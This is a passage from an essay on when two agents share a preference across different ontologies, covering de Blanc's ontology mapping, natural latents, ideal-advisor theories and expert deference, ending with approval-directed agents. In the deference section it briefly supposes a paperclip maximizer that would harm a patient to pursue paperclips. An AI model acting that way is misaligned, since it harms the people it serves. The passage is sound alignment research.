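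They conclude that we need *normative assumptions*, which define what counts as evidence of a preference or of a mistake. We can't derive these assumptions from observations alone. Nesov's remark that he would disown a response once he recognized it as an error could serve as one. In an online discussion of the same problem, a commenter suggested another, that agents learn. A toddler who is repeatedly offered a cricket and a cupcake might at first eat the cricket and cry, but by the fiftieth time reliably eat the cupcake and smile. That toddler presumably prefers cupcakes. This inference is sensible for toddlers, but the observations also fit a toddler who prefers crickets and gets worse at choosing them. We reject that explanation because we assume that practice usually makes people better at getting what they want.

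The theorem is about behaviour, so it doesn't rule out Nesov's hope of finding more inside the program. But source code also needs interpretation. In the same discussion, another participant asked whether a chess program that holds on to its bishops intends to keep them, or wants to win and overvalues bishops because somebody programmed it badly. We might find in the code that a bishop counts as five pawns instead of the usual three, but that would fit either explanation. A separate, labelled goal that the piece values were meant to serve would help, but nobody has found a goal labelled like that in a human brain.

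Nesov said elsewhere that he expected programs with different source code to have different preferences, except where the difference didn't affect what a program did or how it did it. That would make shared preferences extremely rare. It would also be awkward for anyone designing a Friendly AI, which has to share a human's preference while running very different code.

### Rosa in a box

Boxing does let Rosa's preference cover strategies that track distinctions missing from her own vocabulary. Suppose patients with bacterial fevers usually have a yellow coating on the tongue and patients with viral fevers usually don't. Rosa's eyes register the colour, even though she has never connected it with anything. One strategy she could follow is to give the drug to patients with yellow tongues and have the others rest. This strategy is on her list whether or not she has a concept of bacteria, so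 her preference has to rank it. It is also on Stefan's and Tilda's lists if their inputs match hers.

The tongue strategy ranks above giving everyone the drug if Rosa wants healthy days, and below it if she wants everyone with a fever to have the drug. Her behaviour and her ratings fit either ranking. To find out which is hers, somebody would have to decide whether her treatment of viral patients expresses her aim or is a mistake she makes because she lacks a concept. whpearson's objection calls for this decision, which boxing leaves to the extraction method that Nesov didn't have.

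He was right that a difference in ontology can't keep two rankings of the same strategies from matching. But the rankings have to come from people like Rosa, who think in terms of fevers or spirits, and whoever extracts the rankings has to interpret those thoughts. Some of the possible world programs contain witches, so the interpreter could give the ewe's owner a ranking that represents a wish to free the ewe from witchcraft, or one that represents a wish for her to be healthy. The two rankings may differ on whether the owner should ever accept the vets' drug.

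In April 2010, Nesov insisted that nobody should build a Friendly AI without an exact and complete definition of preference. After some months of further work, he concluded that extracting preference exactly was impossible. He now thought that people can only guess at rules for working out what they care about, and that an AI built from such rules would be one more fallible guide. cousin_it objected that a human mind is a computer of finite complexity, so a person with a complete description of it would know what they cared about, apart from whatever they hadn't yet deduced. Nesov replied that this sense of "know" was unhelpful, because in the same sense everyone already knows what they should do, apart from their moral uncertainty.

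## Translating a preference from one ontology to another

Interpreting a person's thoughts about fevers or spirits already involves some translation. One can also translate explicitly, by restating the judge's preference in the more accurate ontology and making the comparison there. In 2011, de Blanc worked out a way to do this for very small ontologies.

### Four squares and five

His agent starts with an ontology O₀ and a utility function U over its states, and then comes to believe that another ontology, O₁, is more accurate. Both are *finite state models*, in which the world is always in one of a finite number of hidden states. For every action x, a transition matrix Tˣ gives the probability that the world moves from any state to any other. The agent then receives a signal, and an output matrix A gives the probability of each signal in each state. The agent has the same actions and signals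 in both models.

In the example, the agent thinks it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it steps into the wall at either end. It sees whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Nothing here is random, so the matrices contain only zeros and ones. For a step to the right, the matrix sends squares 1, 2, 3 and 4 to squares 2, 3, 4 and 4. The agent wants to stand at the right end, so U assigns a value of 1 to square 4 and 0 to the others.

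The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. Intuitively, it should now stand at the new right end. De Blanc allows that it might stop one step short, since the corridor is longer than it expected, but he finds any other answer counterintuitive.

To calculate the answer, he looks for a map φ from the new ontology to the old one. For each new state x, φ gives the probability that x counts as each old state y. The utility of the new state is then an average of old utilities:

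U₁(x) = Σ φ(y | x) · U(y).

He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models are *isomorphic*, meaning identical except for the labels, φ should match the labels. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should come close to doing so. To measure how close it comes, he adds a second map, from the old ontology to the new one. He calls it φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse.

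With a good pair of maps, each model can simulate the other. To predict a step in the long corridor, we translate the agent's position into the old ontology, take the step there and translate the result back. So φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ, and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. The signals should match too, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ to A₀. For closeness he uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ p log(p/q), which measures how badly the probabilities Q predict events that really follow P. Adding up the divergences of the matrices' columns, he chooses the maps that minimize

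Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

His program started from random maps and improved them step by step until no small change helped. This is the best φ from ten runs:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

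And this is the φ⁻¹ that goes with it:

| | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent cares only about old square 4, so its new utility function is the bottom row of φ, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The agent should stand at the right end, as intuition suggests.

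The fit is worse in the middle. Suppose the agent steps right from the third of the five squares to the fourth. The third square corresponds about equally to old squares 2 and 3, so in the old ontology the step takes the agent to old square 3 or 4. Translating back gives a 50% chance of the fifth square, 36% of the fourth and 14% of the third, so the best map predicts the wrong square. De Blanc observes that translating there and back nearly recovers the original information, which is true at the two ends of the corridor, but the middle square comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

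The method works only for finite models, and the calculation is intractable for large ones. His program also got stuck at several local optima, so a single run may not find the best map. He leaves open what to do when an agent gets new sensors or limbs, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, and when the world is continuous.

### When nothing corresponds to a soul

Suppose a believer's model of his neighbour has two states, "on earth" and "in heaven". On earth the neighbour answers when spoken to, and in heaven he is silent and never comes back. An unbeliever's model has the states "alive" and "dead", with the same signals and the same chance of passing from one to the other. The two models are isomorphic, so de Blanc's requirements force φ to match "dead" with "in heaven". If the believer gave heaven a utility of 1 and earth 1/2, then after losing his faith he would prefer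 his neighbour dead to alive.

The columns of φ have to add up to 1, so it always matches every new state with something in the old ontology. It can't represent the possibility that nothing there corresponds to a corpse with no soul.

One could instead keep the old ontology and set the number of souls to zero, as Wei Dai suggested for gods. If the believer's utility function counts saved souls, every outcome then has a utility of zero. The believer would permit a third agent who is sure there are no souls to do anything, including murder.

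People who lose their faith rarely stop wanting anything or start wanting to harm their neighbours. whpearson gives the example of a believer who stops believing in souls and considers cryonics. Two such believers, Vera and Willem, both want souls to be saved and give every fellow believer the same advice, until both lose their faith. Vera had cared about salvation because it meant that people would go on existing, so she signs up to be frozen. Willem had cared about it because God wanted it, so he sees no point in cryonics. Both have carried over something they valued, and no fact about souls could show that one of them translated the preference correctly and the other didn't.

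While they still believed, we might have used the third-agent criterion to tell them apart, by asking each what an unbeliever should do about cryonics. But both might have answered that the unbeliever should go to church. We would see their different reasons only if they took the person's unbelief as given and their reasons were already settled.

Roko Mijic, who had discussed ontological crises with de Blanc in 2009, thought the problem "really bites" in cases like souls and the expectation of future experience.

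### Wei Dai's two proposals

In 2010, Nesov called the ontology problem a "show-stopper" for any attempt to write down human preferences about the real world, and proposed syntactic preference as a way around it. Dai replied that there were at least two other ways.

His first proposal was to copy what humans do. People seem able to carry their preferences from one ontology to another when they have to, so one could find out how they do it and program the same procedure into an AI. De Blanc made a similar suggestion at the end of his paper.

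People may have no procedure for translating their preferences into a new ontology, and if they do have one, it may not always work. A commenter in a related thread gave the example of personal identity. Many moral intuitions concern "me in the future", and they become unclear if a machine can copy a person. Someone might agree to use a teleporter that destroys the original after a delay, but the original might object when the time comes.

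In another discussion, one participant imagined combining the values of classical economics, in which people care only about their own pleasure, with those of a hippie who thinks people give off good and bad energy. The two views are mostly about different things, and the philosophical work of reconciling them might never end. Another participant saw no reason to expect a mathematical principle to settle such cases. An AI could instead learn how human preferences change over time. It might then be able to predict that Vera will sign up and Willem won't, but the prediction wouldn't show whether either still has the preference they started with.

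Dai's second proposal was to find the true ontology and translate human preferences into it once and for all. His candidate was the collection of all mathematical structures. Whatever physicists discover, the universe will correspond to some structure, so a preference that covers every structure will already cover that one.

Dai and Mijic disagreed about whether one translation would be enough. Mijic had argued that an agent smaller than the universe must state its goals in an approximate ontology, and so must restate them whenever it finds a better one. Dai replied that the agent could store an exact goal in compressed form. It might then lack the computing power to work out which action best serves the goal, but the goal would stay the same. Mijic accepted this for agents whose preferences can be compressed, probably including humans. He still thought there might be a series of shocks as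 severe as the discovery that mental states are physical, and was suspicious of what a correct theory of quantum gravity might bring, but he also found a single shock plausible.

Nesov objected that nobody can say what "all mathematical structures" are. He argued, citing the philosopher Steve Awodey, that any given foundation for mathematics covers only part of what people could invent. Dai sympathized with this view and thought formalizing the idea would be very hard but perhaps not impossible. If Nesov is right, a structure invented later could fall outside the preference, and Dai's single translation would become a series of translations.

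Mijic also worried about a structure in which every action has every logically possible consequence, each for a different copy of the agent. A preference over all structures still has to determine an action there, but that action would have almost nothing to do with what the agent cared about before. The agent can make its actions matter again by giving some consequences more weight than others. Mijic objected that a theist who gave most weight to worlds with a god would then be correct to pray. Nesov answered that people can't choose their weights, because the weights are part of the program that makes their decisions. He thought human theists have ordinary weights but reason from them incorrectly.

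Dai suggested that the weights might represent how much one cares about different parts of reality, though he hadn't given up on an objective measure. His suggestion creates a problem for the third-agent criterion. If initial weights are a form of caring, two paperclip maximizers with different initial hunches about the iron ore no longer share a preference, because one of them cares more about worlds with ore in the north. The judge would then have to supply some of the probabilities that the criterion takes from C.

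### Concepts with a guaranteed counterpart

A translation only has to cover what the judge cares about, not a whole ontology. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out that humans care about latent variables in their own models of the world. So it would help to know which latent variables are certain to have counterparts in another agent's model.

*Natural Latents* answers this for Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may explain them differently. Suppose they look at a pond and a rain barrel every morning. After a frosty night both are frozen. The ice on the pond may be clear or white and the barrel may be split or whole, and these details are independent of each other. After a mild night both are liquid, the pond may be calm or rippled, and the barrel may be full or half empty, again independently. Alice explains what she sees by whether there was frost. Her variable, Λ,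 has two properties:

- *Mediation*: given Λ, the observations X₁ (the pond) and X₂ (the barrel) are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: either observation alone is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A variable with both properties is a *natural latent*. Bob may know nothing of frost and explain the same mornings by the motion of molecules. The theorem requires only that his variable satisfy mediation. His variable then determines Alice's, so anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can work out whether there was frost.

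To see why, suppose that some value of Bob's variable left it open whether there was frost. Given that value, the pond could be frozen, and the barrel could be liquid. Since the two are independent given Bob's variable, the pond could be frozen and the barrel liquid on the same morning. But Alice and Bob agree that this never happens.

Alice gets this guarantee only if her variable is a natural latent. Bob can use the complete state of the pond as his variable, because once he knows it, the pond gives him no further information about the barrel. For Alice's variable to be a function of his, she must be able to determine it from the pond alone. Bob could equally well use the complete state of the barrel, so she must also be able to determine her variable from the barrel alone. If she included the wind in her variable, and the wind ruffled only the pond, nothing in the barrel's state would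 correspond to it.

Temperature works in much the same way. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizable region gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and distant regions are almost independent once the temperature is known. This helps with de Blanc's agent, which wants to keep a region at a certain temperature and then learns quantum physics. If the agent's new model makes the same predictions and accounts for what the regions have in common, its variables nearly determine the temperature.

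Real cases are rarely exact. If the pond froze without the barrel on one night in a thousand, only a trivial label could be read with certainty from either. In 1973, Gács and Körner defined the largest label that two observers can each compute alone, and information theorists have studied it since. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) points out that this label is trivial for most distributions of practical interest.

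*Natural Latents* therefore includes an approximate theorem, with errors measured in bits (one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss). Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The two majorities usually match unless the bias is very close to one half. If every bias is initially equally likely, someone who has seen only one batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. By the theorem, any variable that makes the batches independent, such as the coin's bias, leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the majority.

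That guarantee doesn't cover souls, because nobody can tell what happened to a soul from either of two separate observations. A commenter on the paper said more generally that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining.

The proofs assume that both agents make exactly the same predictions about the chosen observations, and the guarantee can fail if their predictions differ slightly. So the theorem may not cover a superintelligence that predicts some part of the world only a little better than humans do, as another commenter had hoped. A related version, based on program lengths, handles small differences better.

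### Later results

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who wrote *Natural Latents*, also use a looser kind of natural latent, which may contain random noise and is easier to test for in data. In August 2025 they announced a proof that wherever a loose latent exists, a strict one also exists, with an error at most about nine times as large. A step in the proof was invalid. A year later, Lorell used language models to produce a new, computer-checked proof, but with a factor of 1,771 instead of nine. Others have since reduced the factor to 96, and numerical tests suggest the true factor is close to 2.

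If a loose latent's errors add up to 0.001 bits, a factor of 1,771 gives an error bound of almost 1.8 bits, which is useless for a yes-or-no concept like frost, while a factor of 96 gives a bound below 0.1 bits.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* extends the idea to models with many concepts. A natural latent is a single variable for everything a group of observations has in common. In condensation, each set of observations can have its own variable. For example, frost might affect the pond, the barrel and the mill wheel, while a quarrel between the miller and the baker affects only the mill and the bakery.

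*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) gives an example with 36 points on a plane, which form four clusters in two groups. One model predicts each point from all the earlier ones, and another uses variables for the centres of the clusters and groups. A model's score on a set of points compares the total information in all the variables that contribute to that set with the information in the points themselves. The first model does perfectly on the first few points but badly on most other sets, because including a late point means counting all the variables before it. The model with centres does much better.

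If Alice's and Bob's models both score perfectly on every set, then Bob's variable for a set, together with his variables for all larger sets containing it, determines Alice's variable for that set. The agreement between two natural latents is a special case. Condensation therefore offers counterparts for more of an agent's concepts, although each counterpart may combine several of the other agent's variables. *Condensation and Relevance* describes the shared aim of both theories as getting from agreement on a few observables, such as instrument readings, to agreement on abstract concepts.

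### Comparing translated preferences

With a good map φ from C's ontology to A's, a judge can advise an agent whose outcomes don't appear in the judge's own utility function. The prescription P(A, C) becomes

the action a that maximizes Σ p_C(x | a) · u_A(φ(x)),

where u_A(φ(x)) is an average if φ gives only probabilities. A shepherd who cares only about frost can now advise a physicist who thinks only in molecules. The familiar test for sameness works again too. A judge B with a molecular ontology shares the shepherd's preference if u_B(x) = a · u_A(φ(x)) + b for every x, with a positive.

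Lang and Forré define an exact map between ontologies for the features that evaluators care about. Let λ̂(ξ) list the features of a course of events ξ in one ontology, and let λ(ξ) list them in another. A *linear ontology translation* is a linear function Ψ with Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) for every ξ. For example, suppose one baker counts loaves and rolls separately, and another counts only "pieces of bread". Then Ψ adds the loaves to the rolls. If the second baker values a piece of bread at 3, the translated preference assigns a value of 3 to each loaf and each roll.

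Even with a perfect map φ, a translated preference is indifferent between any two new states that φ sends to the same old state. The second baker might have preferred loaves if someone had pointed out the difference, just as Rosa might have changed her treatment of viral fevers, but translation alone can't reveal this.

Approximate maps can also stop sameness of preference from being transitive, as an equivalence relation should be. Suppose de Blanc's agent had wanted to stand on the third of its four squares, with utilities 0, 0, 1, 0. In the five-square ontology these become 0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0. If φ⁻¹ then translates them for another agent that believes in four squares, they become roughly 0, 0.13, 0.86, 0. Each translation counts as preserving the preference, yet the first and last agents use the same ontology and want different things. If C had to choose between squares 1 and 2, the last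 agent would prefer that C choose square 2, while the first would be indifferent.

Sometimes several maps fit equally well. Xenia has twin lambs, Bess and Nell, which look and behave exactly alike. A shepherd keeps one in a warm pen and the other in a cold one, and sometimes swaps them. Xenia's model has two states, "Bess is warm" and "Nell is warm", and she wants Bess to be warm. Her neighbour Yannick's model has the states "the firstborn is warm" and "the second-born is warm", and he wants the firstborn to be warm.

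One map matches Bess with the firstborn, and another matches her with the second-born. Both get a perfect score by de Blanc's criterion, because the models have the same structure either way and he rules out any appeal to labels. Suppose C is a shepherd who was at the birth and must decide which lamb goes in the warm pen. Xenia and Yannick give him the same advice under one map and opposite advice under the other. Averaging the two maps would make Xenia indifferent between the lambs, and it would score worse, because translating there and back would lose track of which lamb is where.

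More information could break the tie. If Xenia gave the name Bess to the lamb that stood up first, and Yannick knows that the firstborn stood up first, a larger model that includes this detail has only one good map. But if nothing in Xenia's mind or in her dealings with the lambs connects Bess with one birth rather than the other, there is no definite answer to whether she shares Yannick's preference. This problem never arises with natural latents, because both agents can infer them from the same observations. Alice and Bob can both infer frost from a frozen pond, whatever Bob calls it, so nobody could mistakenly match Bob's word for frost with mild nights.

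## Giving the judge more knowledge, or letting it defer

Besides translating the judge's existing preference, one could try to improve the judge. whpearson objected that people with simple ontologies would be judging people with accurate ones, then asked whether the judges needed infinite resources and whether having them would solve the problem. Nesov had already said that a preference is what an agent would want on reflection with infinite computing power. But more computing power only gives a judge more time to think, and a judge can also lack knowledge.

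### More thinking and more knowledge

Rosa, the healer who knows only "fever", prescribes the drug for every fever because on average it does more good than rest. If the averages are all she has to think about, more time to think won't change her prescription. Stefan, the doctor who wants exactly what she wants, will go on prescribing rest for viral fevers.

But suppose Rosa remembers the colour of every patient's tongue and how each patient fared, and that only bacterial fevers turn the tongue yellow. With unlimited computing power, she could try every way of sorting her patients and find that the drug gains ten days for those with yellow tongues and loses five for the others. She would then have a new concept without examining any new patients. A colour-blind healer with the same patients could never form that concept by thinking. So reflection can repair a judge's ontology only if the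 judge already has the right evidence, and only if inventing new concepts counts as reflection.

Giving the judge new knowledge is more direct. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong discussion, concerns Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should aim for what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. One comment describes a man who is about to drink a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water. The AI builds a model of how he makes decisions, separates his values from his beliefs, replaces his beliefs with its own and runs the model again. The model now rejects the glass and asks for water. In the notation used so far, it chooses

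the action a that maximizes Σ p_AI(x | a) · u_A(x).

This works because the man's values and the AI's beliefs are both about water and bleach. It would also work for Rosa if she values healthy days, because Stefan's beliefs are about healthy days too. If she values giving the drug to everyone with a fever, new beliefs won't change her prescriptions. If a judge values souls and the AI's beliefs concern only particles, there is no x to sum over. According to the comment, an accurate model of a human's decisions would also be very messy, and it would be hard to get a coherent utility function out of it.

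### The advice of a fully informed self

Philosophers had long worked on a similar idea. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed about himself and his situation and reasoned without error. Such theories are called *ideal-advisor theories*. In the post that opened the LessWrong discussion, crazy88 and a co-author explain why the advisor's own wants are a poor guide to the person's good. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of that person already knows and so has no wish to look it up.

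Michael Smith drew the same distinction for reasons to act. *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert, 2016) retells his main example. A woman has just lost a humiliating game of squash and is so angry that she wants to smash her racquet into her opponent's face. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. If the real player followed that *example* and walked over, she would hit her opponent. The rational version would *advise* her to leave the court and calm down, and Smith holds that this is what she has reason to do.

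Write A⁺ for the fully informed and rational version of A. The example is then P(A⁺, A⁺), what A⁺ thinks A⁺ should do, and the advice is P(A⁺, A), what A⁺ thinks A should do. These are the two formulas that Nesov and whpearson discussed, with an ideal judge in place of the real one. The natural repair of the third-agent criterion therefore uses advice:

A and B have the same preference if P(A⁺, C) = P(B⁺, C) for every C.

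Two paperclip maximizers who disagree about where the iron ore is would pass this test even if they advised the digger based on the facts rather than on what the digger knows, because their ideal versions both know where the ore is.

An advisor has to treat some of the advised person's psychology as fixed, such as the squash player's temper, and some as open to correction. Tubert suggests separating the two by whether a desire is *motivated*, meaning that it depends on other desires through reasoning. For example, a man may want to drink from a certain glass because he wants a gin and tonic and believes the glass contains one. If it contains petrol, the advisor should ignore his desire for the glass. An *unmotivated* desire, such as a sudden craving for pickles, doesn't depend on any other desire, and the advisor takes it as given.

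This partly answers whpearson's question about how to separate an agent's epistemic state from the rest of its mind, because a desire that rests on a belief can be corrected along with the belief. It doesn't help when someone has an unmotivated desire for souls to be saved, because Tubert's advisor has to take that desire as given even if there are no souls.

Ideal judges could also agree too much. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith claimed that the desires of fully rational creatures will converge. If he is right and the paperclip maximizer can become fully rational, its ideal version would give every C the same advice as a human's ideal version, so the two would have the same preference under the repaired criterion. The collapse argument reaches the same conclusion by moving the judges into C's mind instead of improving them. Sobel (1999) argues in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*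 that Smith gives no adequate reason to expect convergence. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) rejects the book's account of how reason can criticize desires that don't derive from other desires, though he thinks a better account is available.

### Whether one mind could know enough

The repaired criterion also assumes that A⁺ exists and still has A's preference. Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* and Rosati (1995) give reasons to doubt both assumptions.

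Sobel starts from the claim that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. A nun who has lived as a gambler may experience the convent differently from one who hasn't. The best remedy he can find is for the advisor to live each life in turn, with amnesia after each, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a new point of view may be quite unlike living it, and the procedure might drive the advisor mad. He adds that an advisor's outlook would change over time, so each person has many advisors, who may disagree. An advisor used to perfection might also conclude that the ordinary person being advised would be better off dead.

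Rosati's objection is about personality. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, contrasts choosing a life with choosing an ice cream. Eating licorice ice cream instead of peach doesn't change a person's tastes. Someone who chooses between a life of sympathy and a life of deliberate obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop, and normally has to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality left with which to prefer one to the other. Rosati also argues that a person might not care what her advisor wants. For example, the advisor needs empathy to understand how much the person's blunt remarks hurt her friends, but if the person has no empathy herself, an empathetic advisor's wishes may mean nothing to her.

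The worry about the criterion is that P(A⁺, C) concerns the preference of A⁺, who may have acquired it along with the knowledge. If medical school taught Rosa about viruses and also made her care about her reputation, her agreement with another graduate wouldn't show that they had agreed before medical school.

Another comment in the LessWrong discussion suggests that the advisor can know how an experience would change someone without going through the change. The commenter expects that taking heroin would make him think it was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want that prediction to count as a reason to give it to him. On this approach, the possible lives are judged by A's present values, and the advisor only predicts what those lives would be like. This answers Sobel's amnesia cases if a description of a life is enough to judge it by, but Sobel denies that it is.

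The same commenter traces the advisor's contempt for ordinary life to loss aversion. People typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain, so an advisor used to perfection would experience an ordinary life as an enormous loss. Loss aversion already leads people into circular preferences, and any procedure that produces a consistent utility function would have to remove it.

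gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, rejects Sobel's assumption that the advisor must never err. Any agent can be made to err, whatever its moral system, for instance by asking it about a bomb that goes off if a certain program ever halts. An advisor that is usually right may be good enough for giving advice. It isn't good enough for the third-agent criterion, which requires agreement about every C. Two fallible advisors with the same aim could make different mistakes, and forgiving a few disagreements would make sameness of preference intransitive.

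Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to advisors who know everything. One could instead give a person all the information she can take in. Rosa could surely learn to tell two fevers apart without becoming someone else. But two judges with the same aim can differ in what they are able to learn. If Rosa can learn about viruses and another healer can't, they will disagree about viral fevers even after both have learned all they can.

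Sobel's many disagreeing advisors could also form a parliament. crazy88 and the co-author consider an AI that simulates several versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and lets them vote and trade. Each member lives only one life, so none needs amnesia. They offer this as a way for an AI to learn roughly what someone values, not as a definition of value. The criterion for sharing a preference is a definition, so its verdicts would depend on the parliament's exact rules. Two people might share a preference if their parliaments decide by majority, but not if the members trade votes.

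David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone should idealize. In a passage that a reader quotes in the comments on gwern's post, he uses the example of a watch. We check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would always be right and we would have no reason to check. Similarly, if a judge's preference is just what the judge prescribes, it is unclear why an informed judge's prescriptions should count for more.

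The case of the man with the bleach suggests an answer. He wants water, and that gives him a reason to prefer an informed judgment about the glass. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the similar case of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and would be unhappy. But this answer relies on an aim that we can identify before idealizing, which is water in his case and presumably happiness in hers. To apply it to Rosa, we would already have to know whether she wants healthy days or the drug for every fever.

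### Letting an expert decide

A judge who can't learn what Stefan knows might still let him choose. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) worked out when this is rational. In their account, A defers to an expert if, for any decision, A would rather have it made with the expert's probabilities than with A's own. They compare this to being willing to give the expert power of attorney.

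The difficulty is that good experts may doubt their own expertise. Suppose a matron thinks a patient's fever is equally likely to be bacterial or viral. Of two specialists who have seen the patient, one puts the chance of a bacterial fever at 90% and the other at 20%. The matron knows that the first specialist is better informed if the fever is bacterial, and the second if it is viral, but neither specialist knows which of them is better informed.

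The drug and rest are each worth 2.5 healthy days by her own probabilities. By the first specialist's probabilities, the drug is worth 8.5 days and rest 0.5. By the second's, the drug is worth −2 days and rest 4. If she lets the better-informed specialist decide, a bacterial patient will get the drug and gain ten days, and a viral patient will rest and gain five. She should hand over the decision, because that averages 7.5 days, compared with 2.5 if she decides herself.

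Yet she shouldn't simply adopt the expert's opinion. If she learned that the better-informed specialist puts the chance of a bacterial fever at 90%, she would know who that specialist was and could be certain that the fever was bacterial. Under the traditional rule, *Reflection*, she would be 90% sure. Under a popular amendment, *New Reflection*, she would adopt the opinion the expert would have after learning that he is the expert. This gives the right answer here, but the rule is too permissive. Suppose the specialist who counts as the expert always gives the true diagnosis only a 20% chance. His probabilities favour rest for bacterial fevers and the drug for viral ones, so letting him decide would lose 2.5 days on average. He still satisfies New Reflection, because he too would be certain of the right diagnosis if he learned that he was the "expert".

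Dorst and colleagues prove that it is rational to hand over every decision exactly when a condition they call *Total Trust* holds. For every quantity X and every number t,

E_A(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t.

If the matron learns that the better-informed specialist expects at least 8.5 healthy days from the drug, she must expect at least 8.5 herself, and she expects ten. A similar condition that covers only probabilities isn't enough. In one example, a person satisfies it and every opinion the expert might hold favours a bet that pays 29, −3 or −13, but by the person's own probabilities the bet loses 0.26 on average.

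Trust can also be limited to a topic. Dorst and colleagues would trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Rosa could likewise trust Stefan only about fevers.

### Whether deference is circular

Deference seems to answer whpearson's objection, but it makes the criterion circular. If Rosa tells every better-informed third agent to do what it thinks best, she can't give bad advice by overlooking viruses. But she should say this only to agents who share her preference. A paperclip maximizer may know more about fevers than Stefan does, but it would pursue paperclips at the patient's expense. So Rosa has to know who shares her preference before she can defer, and the criterion was supposed to be how she finds that out.

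If judges deferred to everyone, the criterion would be useless. "Do what you think best" prescribes whatever C would choose for itself, so all judges would agree about every C. This is the same result as in the collapse argument.

Suppose instead that judges defer only to better-informed agents who share their preference, and that the third agents are Rosa, Stefan and Tilda, each with a feverish patient. Tilda is the healer who wants as much silver as possible for the guild, and the drug earns the most. She and Rosa know only that their patients have a fever, and everyone agrees that both should give the drug. Stefan knows that his patient has a viral fever.

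| Whose preference Rosa is assumed to share | What Rosa would have Stefan do | Who agrees with her about Stefan |
|---|---|---|
| Stefan's | rest, because she defers to him | Stefan |
| Tilda's | give the drug, because she doesn't defer to him | Tilda |

If we assume that Rosa shares Stefan's preference, she agrees with him about all three patients, and the criterion confirms the assumption. The criterion also confirms the opposite assumption, so the definition has two consistent solutions and provides no way to choose between them.

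Rosa might look for other evidence by following Stefan's advice for a few years and counting her patients' healthy days. She could see that they gain eight on average instead of four without knowing what a virus is. His record would justify trusting him about fevers, but he might be working for a fee that depends on his patients' health, and stop as soon as someone offered him more. She could learn more about his aims from evidence that they had the same upbringing, as the detectives in Samet's story do from their shared police academy. That evidence would be a good reason to believe they share a preference, but it wouldn't help with the definition, which still has to specify what they share.

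The deference that Dorst and colleagues describe avoids the circle. In their definition, the person who defers supplies the value of each option, and the expert supplies only the probabilities. This is the earlier reading of P(A, C) in which A supplies the utilities and C the probabilities. Dorst and colleagues also prove that handing over decisions is rational exactly when the judge expects the expert's estimates to be more accurate than its own, on any reasonable measure of accuracy. This condition is about the expert's beliefs, so the judge can check it without knowing what the expert wants.

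Rosa can therefore say, "Do whatever you expect will give the patient the most healthy days." A nurse who follows this instruction and knows that a fever is viral will let the patient rest, which is also what Stefan prescribes. Tilda would say, "Do whatever you expect will earn the guild the most silver," and the nurse would have to give the drug. The criterion now correctly groups Rosa with Stefan, although Rosa still doesn't know what a virus is.

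This works because Rosa is ignorant only about means, and everyone involved understands what healthy days are. If the ewe's owner told Ines to do whatever she expects will free the ewe from witchcraft, his instruction would permit her to do anything, because she is sure there is no witchcraft and so no treatment is better than another by that standard. If he really wants a healthy ewe, he could say so, and she could follow that instruction. Deferring only on beliefs is therefore a sound answer to whpearson when the third agent can describe the judge's aims and we already know what they are.

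### Approval and latent knowledge in AI

AI researchers have proposed versions of both remedies. In 2014, Paul Christiano described *approval-directed agents*, which take whichever action their human overseer would rate highest after considering it at length. That is, the machine C does P(H, C), where H is the overseer. If Rosa were the overseer, even a machine that could recognize viruses would give every patient the drug. Christiano hoped to improve the overseer's judgment by letting her consult other such agents while she decides.

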